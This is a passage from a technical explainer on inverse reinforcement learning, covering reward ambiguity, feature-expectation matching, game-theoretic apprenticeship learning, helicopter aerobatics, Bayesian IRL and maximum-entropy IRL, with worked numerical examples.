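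The expert's behavior supports neither preference, and Ng and Russell called them heuristics. A person's real objective may well involve nearly tied choices and many small rewards.

They tried the method on a 5-by-5 grid. The expert starts in the lower left corner and heads for the upper right square, which has the only reward and ends the episode. She picks one of the four compass directions, but 30 percent of the time she moves in a random direction. Raising λ made the inferred reward simpler, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a programmer who publishes as Shaz-5 repeated the experiment and got a reward close to the true one. The test suited the method, though, because the true reward was zero on all but one square, and the penalty favors rewards like that.

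Zhu and colleagues ran a larger version in 2025, with 256 squares and a 10 percent chance of a random move. The inferred reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true one, where 1 means the same pattern and a random guess scores about 0. The best policy for the inferred reward matched the expert's on 94 percent of squares. Since the constraints make all of her actions optimal for that reward, the mismatches are presumably squares where several actions are equally good. Solving the problem took 1.65 seconds.

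In the mountain-car experiment, a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to rock back and forth to gather speed. This problem was harder because the car's position and velocity vary continuously, so there are infinitely many states and the learner can't write down an inequality for each one. Ng and Russell used a sample of states instead. They built the reward from 26 bell-shaped curves spread over the car's position, and the learner had to find the weight of each curve. There may be no combination of these curves that makes the expert exactly optimal, so they penalized violations of the inequalities instead of forbidding them. The true reward was −1 for every step until the car reached the top, and the inferred reward captured its structure.

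Both experiments gave the learner the expert's whole policy. Ng and Russell also had a version for the more realistic case of a limited number of recorded trajectories:

1. The learner starts with a random policy and estimates its value and the expert's by averaging over trajectories.
2. It chooses the reward weights that put the expert furthest ahead of every policy it has generated so far.
3. It computes the best policy for that reward, adds it to the collection, and goes back to step 2.

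Ng and Russell tested their algorithm on a continuous version of the grid, a square of side 1 with noisy moves of 0.2, and it found reasonable solutions. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the original algorithm as not very practical but an important first step. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng kept the algorithm's loop but used it only to match the expert's feature totals.

### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

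Multiplying every reward by 3 or adding 10 to all of them leaves the best policy unchanged, as long as the expert can't make the task end sooner. In the two rooms, any two rewards with R(B) > R(A) differ only by a shift and a positive multiple, so they would lead to the same behavior even if someone rewired the buttons. Only rewards that are equal in both rooms are misleading.

Potential shaping is a much larger family of harmless changes. Ng, Harada and Russell studied it in 1999. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state, and whenever the expert moves from s to s′, add

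γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to her reward. Over a whole trajectory the additions are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Each positive term cancels the negative term that follows it, and only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every policy that starts in s₀ loses the same amount, so their ranking stays the same, whatever the transition probabilities are.

For example, let Φ be 5 in room B and 0 in room A. Moving from A to B now earns an extra 4.5 points, but every later step in B loses half a point. After discounting, those losses add up to 4.5 and cancel the gain. An expert with this extra reward behaves exactly like one without it, so an observer can't tell them apart, and people who use the learned reward don't need to.

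Adding a third room, C, with its own button in every room, creates a harmful ambiguity. The expert still always goes to B, so the condition becomes R(B) ≥ R(A) and R(B) ≥ R(C), which leaves open whether she prefers A or C. This makes no difference while B is available. Rewards of 0, 1 and 0.9 for A, B and C explain everything she did, and so do rewards of 0.9, 1 and 0. But if B closes, a learner with the first set of rewards will go to C, and a learner with the second will go to A.

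### Why a noisy expert reveals more

An expert who made mistakes would have revealed whether she prefers A or C, provided her mistakes depended on how much reward she lost by making them. Suppose she is Boltzmann-rational and goes to B 70 percent of the time, C 20 percent and A 10 percent. She goes to C twice as often as A, so she must prefer C. If the learner knows how noisy her choices are, it can also calculate by how much. Under the exponential rule, with γ at 0.9, R(C) exceeds R(A) by log(2)/0.9, or about 0.77. An expert who slipped 30 percent of the time into a room picked at random would reveal no more than a perfect one, because her slips would not depend on her reward.

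Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what several kinds of data leave ambiguous about the reward, even when the data are unlimited. They call a reward partially identifiable when the data fit more than one candidate.

| What the learner observes | Changes to the reward that it cannot detect |
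|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| The choice probabilities of a Boltzmann-rational expert | Potential shaping; moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average |
| Noisy comparisons of pairs of trajectories, in which larger differences in reward make the better one a more likely choice | Potential shaping with the same Φ in every starting state; any change to the reward for transitions that cannot happen |
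| The total reward of each trajectory | Potential shaping with Φ = 0 in every starting state; any change to the reward for transitions that cannot happen |

Whether an ambiguity matters depends on what the learner will do with the reward. For planning in the same environment, every row is good enough because all the remaining candidates have the same optimal policies. The last three rows also determine the ranking of all policies.

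The second row is not good enough in a new environment. One reward might give a point for pressing the B button, and another might give a point for arriving in B. As long as the button always leads to B, the two give the same points for the same actions. Skalse and Abate proved that for any true reward and any change in the transition probabilities, there is a second reward that looks identical in the old environment but can favor any action in the new one, wherever the action's consequences have changed. Comparisons of trajectories can't distinguish these rewards either, unless someone asks the expert about trajectories that were impossible in the old environment.

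All of these results assume that the learner knows how the expert turns a reward into choices. If it doesn't, it also has to separate her mistakes from her goals.

### Two environments or two levels of patience

Cao and colleagues showed when a second set of observations removes the ambiguity. Their expert, who closely resembles the Boltzmann-rational one, maximizes her reward plus a bonus for keeping her choices random. A known number τ sets the size of the bonus. Her reward may depend on both the state and the action.

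They first described every reward that fits what she does. Write π(a|s) for the probability that she takes action a in state s, and T(s′|s,a) for the probability that she then lands in s′. Choose any value v(s) for each state. Exactly one reward fits her policy and gives the states those values:

f(s,a) = τ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′. A count of the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state.

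These free numbers matter because the expert's choices mix what she enjoys now with what she expects later. In the earlier example with two rooms and two buttons, if she presses the B button 90 percent of the time from either room, with τ = 1 and γ = 0.9, one explanation is that she likes the button itself, and pressing it is worth 2.20 points more than pressing the other. Another is that she likes room B, and being there is worth 2.44 points more than being in A. She gets that benefit one step later, so it counts for 0.9 × 2.44 = 2.20 when she chooses. The two explanations predict exactly the same behavior.

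Now an electrician swaps the wires, so that each button leads to the other room. If she likes the button, she will keep pressing it and spend 90 percent of her time in room A. If she likes room B, she will press the other button 90 percent of the time. Her behavior after the swap therefore shows whether she likes the button or the room.

Observing a less patient expert with the same reward would also show whether the expert likes the button or room B. At γ = 0.5, an expert who likes the button still presses it 90 percent of the time, while one who likes room B presses the button only 77 percent, because the benefit comes later and counts for less.

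Cao and colleagues proved in general that if two experts share a reward but have different enough transition probabilities or discount factors, their policies together determine the reward up to an added constant. The differences are large enough if any change to the values in both environments that still gives the same reward in each must shift the values in at least one environment by the same amount in every state. This condition is either met or not, but when a pair of environments barely meets it, small errors in the estimated choice probabilities cause large errors in the reward.

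An assumption can sometimes replace the second environment. If the learner assumes that the expert cares about rooms and not about buttons, only the second explanation remains. Cao and colleagues give exact conditions under which this works in general. The learner is then relying on an assumption that it cannot check using the original recordings.

### Acting when several rewards still fit

Often no second environment is available, and the learner has to act anyway. Most algorithms pick one of the rewards that fit and treat it as the true reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that this gives no reason to expect a good result and no estimate of how bad the result could be.

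Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the option with the smallest loss under the least favorable reward that fits the observed behavior. In the three rooms, suppose that every reward lies between 0 and 1 and that B has closed. Always going to A could lose a full point per step, if A is worth 0 and C is worth 1, and always going to C could lose as much if those values are reversed. Tossing a coin between them loses at most half a point per step on average, which is the best possible guarantee. Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the data for the task. If it is too high, the learner needs more data before anyone should rely on it. The same behavior has an uninformativeness of zero for the task of acting while B is open.

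When the method outputs a reward rather than a policy, the safest guess is the reward whose greatest distance from any candidate is smallest. Oddly, that reward may not itself fit the expert's behavior.

Planning for the worst case can also make a learner too cautious, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) acknowledge in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, where they minimize the average loss over the candidate rewards instead. A policy's expected total is a weighted sum of rewards, so its average total over the candidates equals its total under their average. The learner only has to compute that average reward, called the centroid, and plan for it as usual.

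Choosing which rewards to average over is the hard part, because the set of candidates is unbounded and the learner has to restrict it. Ramachandran and Amir had given equal weight to every reward whose entries lie between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli showed that this weighting still makes some policies more likely than others before the learner has seen any data. They derived weights under which all policies an expert might demonstrate are equally likely, along with a formula for the resulting centroid.

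But averaging adds no information. In the three rooms, the candidates are symmetric between A and C, so their centroid gives both rooms equal rewards and the learner has no reason to prefer either.

### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

A learner that can choose the environment can look for the missing information. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) studied a learner with a fixed list of environments that share the expert's reward but differ in how actions work. A robotics lab, for example, can easily change an object's weight or friction, while each demonstration takes up a skilled operator's time.

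Their algorithm first cycles through the whole list of environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. Then it calculates how strongly the expert's behavior in each environment depends on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. The expert gives the next demonstration in the environment where there is most to learn, and the algorithm updates its estimate and repeats the process.

Villin and colleagues proved that, after the first phase, the learner's loss in the worst environment on the list shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The length of the list affects only the first phase. In an environment not on the list, some loss may never go away, because it may depend on a part of the reward that no listed environment reveals. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows how noisy the expert is.

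In one experiment, a simulated expert walked through 100 mazes with three goals of different value. A version of the algorithm that skipped the first phase needed 20 demonstrations to match a learner that cycled through the mazes for 100 demonstrations. It often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. In these mazes the expert wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among the ordinary squares.

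Another experiment used randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. Each learner saw 100 demonstrations, and the researchers measured its worst loss across 1,000 environments it had never seen. When the training environments differed from one another in irregular ways, the results were:

| Method | Worst loss in new environments |
|---|---|
| Active choice, without the first phase | 0.126 |
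| Active choice, with both phases | 0.136 |
| Cycling through the environments | 0.196 |
| Behavior cloning in one environment | 0.200 |
| IRL in one environment | 0.244 |

The version without the first phase did best, although the proof does not cover it. Villin and colleagues suspect that their first phase is longer than necessary.

The last two rows contradict the usual argument for IRL, since here the cloned policy transferred better than the inferred reward. The learner allowed a separate reward for each state-action pair, the setting in which a single environment leaves the most ambiguity about the reward. When the training environments were more evenly varied, cloning in one environment again did better than IRL in one environment (0.151 against 0.182), while IRL with active choice reached 0.029.

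## Simulated highway driving: matching the expert without finding the true objective

Many reward functions fit the same behavior, but a learner that only has to do the demonstrated task doesn't have to identify the correct one. Abbeel and Ng proved this in 2004 for objectives that are weighted sums of known features, and tested the idea in simulated highway driving.

### Feature expectations

The designer chooses the features, and only their weights are unknown. Each feature is a number between 0 and 1. The weights can be positive or negative, and their absolute values add up to at most 1, so the reward for a single step lies between −1 and 1.

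A policy's feature expectations are the expected discounted totals of the features:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

This is a list of k numbers, one for each feature. With γ = 0.9, a driver who never leaves the right lane gets 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 for that lane. A driver who splits her time between two lanes might get 6 for the right lane and 4 for the middle one.

Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's value is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, w·μ(π). Now suppose the learner finds a policy π̃ whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, μ_E. Then, whatever the true weights are,

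|V(π̃) − V(expert)| = |w·μ(π̃) − w·μ_E|
≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖
≤ 1 · ε = ε.

The second line is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the third holds because weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1 form a vector of length at most 1. If the expert's totals are 6 and 4 and the learner's are 6.3 and 3.6, the distance between them is 0.5, so the learner's value is within 0.5 of the expert's, whether the expert likes or dislikes the right lane.

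The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still teaches the problem in this form, where the learner matches feature expectations instead of recovering the true weights.

### Searching for a match

Abbeel and Ng's first algorithm, the max-margin method, keeps the loop that Ng and Russell used for recorded trajectories. In each round, the learner finds the weight vector of length at most 1 under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin, t. If t is at most ε, the learner stops. Otherwise, it adds the best policy for those weights to its collection and starts another round.

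When the algorithm stops, the collection contains, for every possible set of weights, at least one policy that does as well as the expert to within ε. Which policy that is depends on the true weights, which the learner still doesn't know. Abbeel and Ng offer two solutions. The designer can test the policies and pick a good one, which takes at most k + 1 tests if the learner first narrows down the collection. Or the learner can pick a policy at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average feature expectations as close as possible to the expert's.

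The projection method tracks a single point instead of searching for the largest margin. The point starts at the first policy's feature expectations, and the weights are the difference between the expert's feature expectations and this point. After computing the best policy for those weights, the learner draws a line from the point to the new policy's feature expectations and moves the point to the place on that line nearest the expert's feature expectations.

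The driver has totals of 6 for the right lane and 4 for the middle, or (6, 4). If the first policy always drives in the middle lane, its totals are (0, 10). Subtracting these from the driver's totals gives (6, −6), so the learner tries a reward that favors the right lane and penalizes the middle one. The best policy for that reward always drives in the right lane, with totals of (10, 0). The line between the two policies passes through (6, 4), so the algorithm stops. The learner will drive in the right lane on 60 percent of its trips and in the middle lane on the other 40 percent.

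The weights are wrong even though the match with the expert is perfect. A driver who actually disliked the middle lane would never have used it. The expert did use it, so if she was acting optimally, she must have been indifferent between the two lanes.

The example also shows that a learner can match the expert's average feature values and still behave differently. The expert may change lanes on every trip, for instance, while the learner never does. Maximum-entropy methods later supplied a rule for choosing among the many policies that can share the same feature expectations. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) sets a stricter target, reproducing the whole distribution of the expert's total reward. This matters if the expert cares about risk, because a policy with a few disastrous trips can have the same average reward as a steady one.

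### How many demonstrations?

Abbeel and Ng's first theorem limits the number of rounds. Both versions of the algorithm stop after at most a constant times

k/((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1 − γ)ε)).

The second theorem covers the realistic case in which the learner has to estimate the expert's feature expectations from m demonstrations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's value falls short of the expert's by no more than ε if

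m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ).

For five features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the first factor is 10/0.1² = 1,000 and the second is log(200), or about 5.3, so about 5,300 demonstrations are enough. That is a lot for modest accuracy, since ε allows an error of 1 point and no policy can earn more than 10.

The highway experiment had 15 features. With the same settings, about 19,000 demonstrations are always sufficient under the theorem, but Abbeel and Ng used one. The proof allows for the worst case, in which an expert's feature totals vary from one extreme to the other between demonstrations. A real driver is far more consistent, and a two-minute drive contains many encounters with traffic.

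### The grid and the highway

The first experiment used a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions of 16 by 16. Each region had a 10 percent chance of containing a reward, and 30 percent of moves went in a random direction. The 64 features recorded which region the learner was in. Abbeel and Ng compared their algorithm with three ways of copying the expert:

- taking the expert's action in any square where she had been seen, and a random action elsewhere
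- choosing actions in each region with the frequencies the expert had used there
- always taking the expert's most common action in the region

Their algorithm came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the other methods needed. It needed even fewer when it knew in advance which regions had rewards. The two methods that used one rule per region never reached the expert's level, because the right direction can differ between squares of the same region. The comparison somewhat favors the new algorithm, since it could plan with the exact transition probabilities, while the copying methods used only the demonstrations.

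In the highway simulator, the learner's car traveled at 25 meters per second (56 mph), faster than all the other traffic. It could drive in any of three lanes or on the grass on either side. Five features recorded its position across the road, and ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. "Nice" meant avoiding collisions above all and preferring the right lane, and "nasty" meant hitting as many cars as possible. The table gives the percentage of time the expert and then the learner spent in each situation.

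| Style (expert / learner) | Collision | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Grass on the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0 / 0 | 13 / 9 | 20 / 23 | 60 / 60 | 7 / 8 |
| Nasty | 12 / 13 | 6 / 10 | 47 / 32 | 47 / 58 | 0 / 0 |
| Right lane, swerving onto the grass to avoid cars | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 71 / 74 | 29 / 26 |
| Grass on the right, returning to the road to hit cars | 6 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 29 / 27 | 71 / 73 |
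| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6 / 5 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The learner reproduced every style recognizably, and most of the inferred weights made sense. For the nice driver, collisions had the largest penalty among the weights Abbeel and Ng printed, and the right lane had the highest reward. But for the driver who ignored other cars, the learner inferred a small positive reward for hitting them (0.009, compared with 0.81 for being in the middle lane). The error made no visible difference on this highway. On a road where the learner could hit more cars without leaving the middle lane, it might do so deliberately if it planned with these weights.

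The researchers, who knew the objective, also influenced the result. After the algorithm had run for 30 rounds, they looked at the policies and chose one for each style. The random mixture would have made this choice unnecessary, but the car would then have driven differently from trip to trip.

### The features decide what counts as a match

The proof assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the listed features. If the reward differs from such a sum by a small amount in every state, the loss grows only in proportion to that amount. If the list omits a feature that matters a lot, the loss can be large.

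*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) gives an example with five squares in a row, with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The expert walks to the right end and then alternates between the last two squares. The learner's only feature is whether it is in the central square. A policy that walks to the left end and alternates between the first two squares has the same feature expectations, so the learner may learn that policy and collect the lowest rewards instead of the highest.

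The teaching risk measures this danger. It is the length of the part of the true weight vector that the learner's features don't capture, and it ranges from 0 to 1 when the full vector has length 1. If the learner matches the expert perfectly on its own features, their true values differ by at most the teaching risk times the distance between their true feature expectations. In the five squares the risk is 1, because the learner's only feature is the one that carries no reward.

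A designer could avoid leaving anything out by giving every state and action its own feature. Abbeel and Ng point out that a weighted sum of these features can express any reward. But their grid would need 65,536 of them, and their formula then calls for almost 200 million demonstrations for an error of a tenth of the largest possible total.

Irrelevant features also cause trouble in practice. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested several methods on a simulated highway with many features irrelevant to the expert's objective. Abbeel and Ng's method chose a different action from the lawful expert 38.6 percent of the time, hardly better than the 42.7 percent of a random policy. Its average speed was 1.05, while the expert's was 2.41. Levine and colleagues' method, which builds new features from the given ones, chose a different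 action from the expert 22.9 percent of the time and averaged a speed of 2.31.

More recent systems learn the features from raw data. In *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024) train a neural network to produce features that distinguish many kinds of behavior. As in the projection method, the difference between the expert's and the learner's feature expectations serves as the reward weights, but the learner adjusts its policy a little at a time instead of solving the whole problem in every round. On ten simulated control tasks, with one demonstration each and no record of the expert's actions, the method scored 16 percent higher on average than competing methods. It assumes that the learned features cover what the expert cares about, which good results on these tasks support but can't prove for others.

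### Doing better than the expert

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, objected that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee bounds the learner's value from above as well as from below, so a learner that matches a bad driver will drive badly. One way to exceed the upper bound is to infer the reward and plan for it. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a learner that knows enough about the reward can earn more than a Boltzmann-rational expert, because it doesn't repeat her mistakes.

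Syed and Schapire found a method that doesn't require inferring the reward. They assumed the designer knows the sign of each feature's weight. The designer can then define every feature so that more of it is better (or at least no worse), for example by scoring the absence of a collision. The weights are then all at least 0 and add up to 1.

They treated learning as a game. The learner chooses a policy, or a random mixture of policies, and an opponent then chooses the weights that make the learner look worst compared with the expert. The value of the game is

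v\* = max over policies, min over weights, of [w·μ(learner) − w·μ_E].

The value v\* is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it stays the same if the opponent chooses first. The learner can then pick the best policy for the opponent's weights, which does at least as well as the expert's policy under those weights. If some policy beats the expert on every feature, v\* is positive. For example, if the expert scores 6 for speed and 5 for safety, and another policy scores 7 and 6, that policy is one point better under any weights the opponent can choose.

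The algorithm starts with equal weights on all features. In each round it computes the best policy for the current weights and compares that policy's feature expectations with the expert's. It then shrinks the weight of each feature, and shrinks it most where the policy did best relative to the expert, so the next policy has to pay more attention to the others. The final result is an equal mixture of all the policies. With enough rounds and demonstrations, its value is at least

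V(expert) + v\* − ε.

The number of rounds grows with log k, compared with k log k for the projection method. *Apprenticeship learning using linear programming* (2008) later turned the problem into a single linear program, which ran up to a hundred times faster and produced one policy instead of a mixture.

Syed and Schapire compared the two approaches in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The "fast" expert was indifferent to collisions. The "bad" expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

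| Demonstration | Expert | Projection method | Syed and Schapire's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast, 1.1 collisions per second | Fast, 1.1 collisions per second | Fast, 0.5 collisions per second |
| Bad expert | Slow, 2.23 collisions and 8 off-road events per second | Same as the expert | Medium speed, no collisions, always on the road |
| None | – | – | Medium speed, no collisions, always on the road |

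The learner improved on the bad expert only by the designer's standards. The expert wanted to hit cars, but the designer had already ruled out that objective by choosing the signs of the features. The results in the last two rows are the same, so the expert's demonstration seems to have contributed nothing. When a designer is unsure of a sign, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. If the designer does this for every feature, v\* drops to zero and the learner goes back to imitating the expert.

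### Helicopters

*An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, 2006) tested these ideas on a radio-controlled helicopter. The researchers recorded a human pilot and used a reward with 24 features, mostly squared deviations from the desired flight path and squared control inputs. They tried to find the weights with the 2004 algorithm, but many of the weights it generated along the way made the helicopter unsafe to fly, which had not mattered in a simulator.

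So they adjusted the weights by hand, following the same idea. After each attempt, they looked for the features on which the helicopter differed most from the pilot and raised or lowered those weights. For instance, the real helicopter oscillated under the first controller for flips but never in the pilot's flips, so they increased the penalty for rapid changes in the controls. The helicopter became the first to perform a flip and a roll at low speed autonomously. It also flew 12 circuits of a "funnel", a steeply pitched sideways circle, with a typical position error of 1.5 meters. Expert pilots can keep that up for one or two circuits.

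The desired flight path was still a problem because the researchers had to write it down themselves. They tried repeatedly to do this for the tic-toc, a maneuver in which the helicopter swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum, and failed every time. The pilot could fly the tic-toc, but never perfectly.

Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, therefore inferred the path the pilot had intended. They collected about ten demonstrations of a maneuver and kept the best five or so. Their model treated each one as a copy of the same intended path, distorted by random errors, slow drift and differences in timing. An algorithm lined up the recordings in time and estimated the path that best explained all of them, subject to the helicopter's physics. Because the pilot made different errors each time, many of them canceled out.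 The researchers could also add what he said he was aiming for, such as staying in one place during a flip.

The reward then penalized departures from the inferred path. The exact weights no longer mattered much, probably because the helicopter could fly that path. The learner also had to estimate the helicopter's dynamics, since no textbook model predicts precisely how a helicopter responds in violent maneuvers. It made a first estimate from 20 minutes of general flight data, corrected it with the demonstrations, and corrected it again after its own flights. On one aerobatic show, the last correction cut the typical position error from 3.29 to 1.75 meters.

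Teaching a new maneuver took less than an hour, and the tic-toc worked on the first attempt. The helicopter also landed safely with its engine off in all 25 attempts, using a target based on the pilot's best demonstration. The pilot agreed that it flew better than he had in his demonstrations.

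## Taxi routes and simulated walkers: learning from noisy demonstrations

The helicopter pilot flew each maneuver a little differently, but he aimed for the same path every time. Drivers often choose entirely different routes between the same two places. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, cite a study of 102 drivers in which only 35 percent of 2,517 trips followed the route a commercial planner rated fastest. They also showed maps to 21 students who drove regularly in Pittsburgh. For the trip the students knew best, they chose among seven routes, and no route got more than eight votes under any conditions. Fifteen students changed routes depending on conditions such as rush hour or fresh snow. Four commercial mapping services recommended three different routes for the same trip.

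Ng and Russell's original method looks for a reward that makes every observed action optimal, so it fails when behavior is inconsistent. If a driver takes the highway on Monday and a local road on Tuesday, and the records show no difference between the two days, the reward must make the two roads exactly equally good. After enough such trips, the only reward left may be zero everywhere, which is useless. Abbeel and Ng's learner can match inconsistent behavior by mixing policies, but many mixtures have the same feature expectations. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues object that nobody had given a principled way to choose among them.

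Probabilistic methods treat the driver's choices as partly random, with better options more likely, so they no longer require every action to be optimal. They search for rewards that make the recorded choices probable. The randomness accounts for what the model leaves out, including the driver's mistakes, her passing moods, and anything she could see that wasn't recorded.

### Bayesian IRL: a probability for every reward

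Ramachandran and Amir start with a prior, which gives each possible reward function a probability before the learner has seen any behavior. They then need the probability of each action under a given reward. Let Q\*(s,a) be the expected total from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Their expert is Boltzmann-rational:

P(a | s, R) = exp(α Q\*(s,a)) / Σ exp(α Q\*(s,b)),

where the sum runs over all actions b that are available in s. The number α measures confidence in the expert. At α = 0 she chooses completely at random, and as α grows she almost always picks the best action. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior, the updated probability of each reward:

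P(R | observations) ∝ P(R) · P(a₁ | s₁, R) · P(a₂ | s₂, R) · …

Suppose there are only two candidate rewards, equally likely at first. Under one, the driver wants to save time, and the highway is worth 2 points more than the local road. Under the other, she dislikes highways, and the local road is worth 1 point more. With α = 1, she would take the highway 88 percent of the time in the first case and 27 percent in the second. The learner sees her take the highway twice and the local road once. An optimal expert could not have made all three choices under either reward. The Boltzmann-rational model gives these choices a probability of 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.092 under the first reward and 0.053 under the second, so the probability that she wants to save time rises from 50 to 64 percent. After 30 trips with the same two-to-one split, it would be above 99 percent.

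The learner cannot infer both α and the scale of the rewards from the choices. Doubling every reward and halving α leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a careless driver with strong preferences looks the same as a careful driver with weak ones. Researchers therefore fix either α or the scale of the rewards.

The prior lets a designer add outside knowledge. A uniform prior treats all rewards within some limits as equally likely. Under a Laplace prior, most rewards are probably close to zero. If the optimal policy is fully known, the most probable reward under this prior is the one that Ng and Russell's algorithm returns, so their preference for small rewards becomes an explicit assumption. For adventure games, Ramachandran and Amir used a prior under which similar states tend to have similar rewards, since it hardly matters whether a door is locked once the player has the treasure. This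 prior produced smaller errors than the uniform and Gaussian priors.

No simple formula gives the posterior's average, so the algorithm, PolicyWalk, takes a random walk through the possible rewards:

1. It starts at a random reward function and computes the best policy for it.
2. It picks a neighboring reward function, which differs slightly from the current one.
3. It checks whether the current policy is still optimal, and repairs it if not. The repair is usually quick because the two rewards are so similar.
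4. It moves to the neighbor if the neighbor is more probable. If the neighbor is only a third as probable, say, it moves there one time in three.

In the long run, the walk visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability, so the average of the visited rewards approaches the posterior mean. The learner then plans for this mean reward, which minimizes its expected loss for the same reason as planning for Lazzati and Metelli's centroid.

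Tests of the Bayesian method used randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states. One expert was a reinforcement learning program stopped before it had finished learning, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method came closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's algorithm, and its policies lost less value. Neither expert chose actions by the Boltzmann formula that the method assumes, so the method can tolerate some mismatch. Systematic mistakes can still mislead it badly.

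### Maximum entropy: a probability for every path

Ziebart and colleagues instead started from Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the learner match the driver's feature totals. That requirement alone permits absurd models. If the driver covers 136 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month, a model could match her totals by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip except one, on which it drives in circles for 136 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges.

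To exclude such models, they chose the probability distribution with the highest entropy among those that match the totals. Entropy is −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), where ζ is a complete path, and it is highest when the probability is spread as evenly as possible. The resulting model favors some paths over others only as much as is needed to match the totals.

The form of the model follows from a short calculation. Write f_ζ for the list of feature totals along path ζ, and f̃ for the driver's average totals. The task is to maximize the entropy subject to

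Σ P(ζ) f_ζ = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1.

The standard method for such problems attaches a multiplier to each constraint: a list of numbers θ for the features, and one number κ for the total probability. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero gives

−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f_ζ + κ = 0,

and therefore

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f_ζ) over all paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multipliers θ act as reward weights. A path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so paths with equal rewards are equally likely. Ziebart and colleagues never had to assume that the driver makes Boltzmann-rational choices between paths, because this follows from matching her totals while assuming as little else as possible.

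Suppose three routes contain 0, 5 and 10 miles of interstate, and the driver averages 6 miles. She might take the first route 40 percent of the time, the second never and the third 60 percent. The maximum-entropy distribution over the routes, in the same order, is 24, 32 and 44 percent, which also averages 6 miles and corresponds to a reward of about 0.06 per mile of interstate.

A learner finds the weights by making the demonstrated paths as probable as possible. The log probability of a path is θ·f_ζ − log Z(θ), and the derivative of log Z(θ) is the model's own expected feature totals. The gradient of the average log probability is therefore

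f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f_ζ,

the driver's feature totals minus the model's. With θ = 0 in the example, all three routes are equally likely and the model averages 5 miles of interstate. The driver averages 6, so the gradient is 1 and the learner raises the weight. The adjustment stops when the totals match. When actions have certain outcomes, there are no false peaks where it could stop too early. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee then applies, and the model's expected reward equals the driver's, whatever her true weights are.

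A city has far too many paths to list, so the algorithm computes the expected totals in two passes. The backward pass gives each place s a number Z_s, the combined weight of all paths from there to the destination:

1. The destination starts with Z = 1 and every other place with 0.
2. For each road a from s to the next place s′, Z_a = exp(reward of a) · Z_s′.
3. Z_s is the sum of Z_a over all the roads leaving s. The algorithm repeats steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.
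4. The probability of taking road a from s is Z_a / Z_s.

The forward pass starts with probability 1 at the origin and moves it along the roads according to these probabilities, one step at a time. Adding up the probability that passes along each road gives the expected number of times a route drawn from the model uses that road. Multiplying this number by the road's features and summing over all roads gives the expected feature totals for the gradient.

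### Three paths from A to B

Ziebart and colleagues use a small example to compare their model of paths with Ramachandran and Amir's model of actions. Three paths with the same reward lead from A to B. Path 3 separates from the others at A, and paths 1 and 2 fork later.

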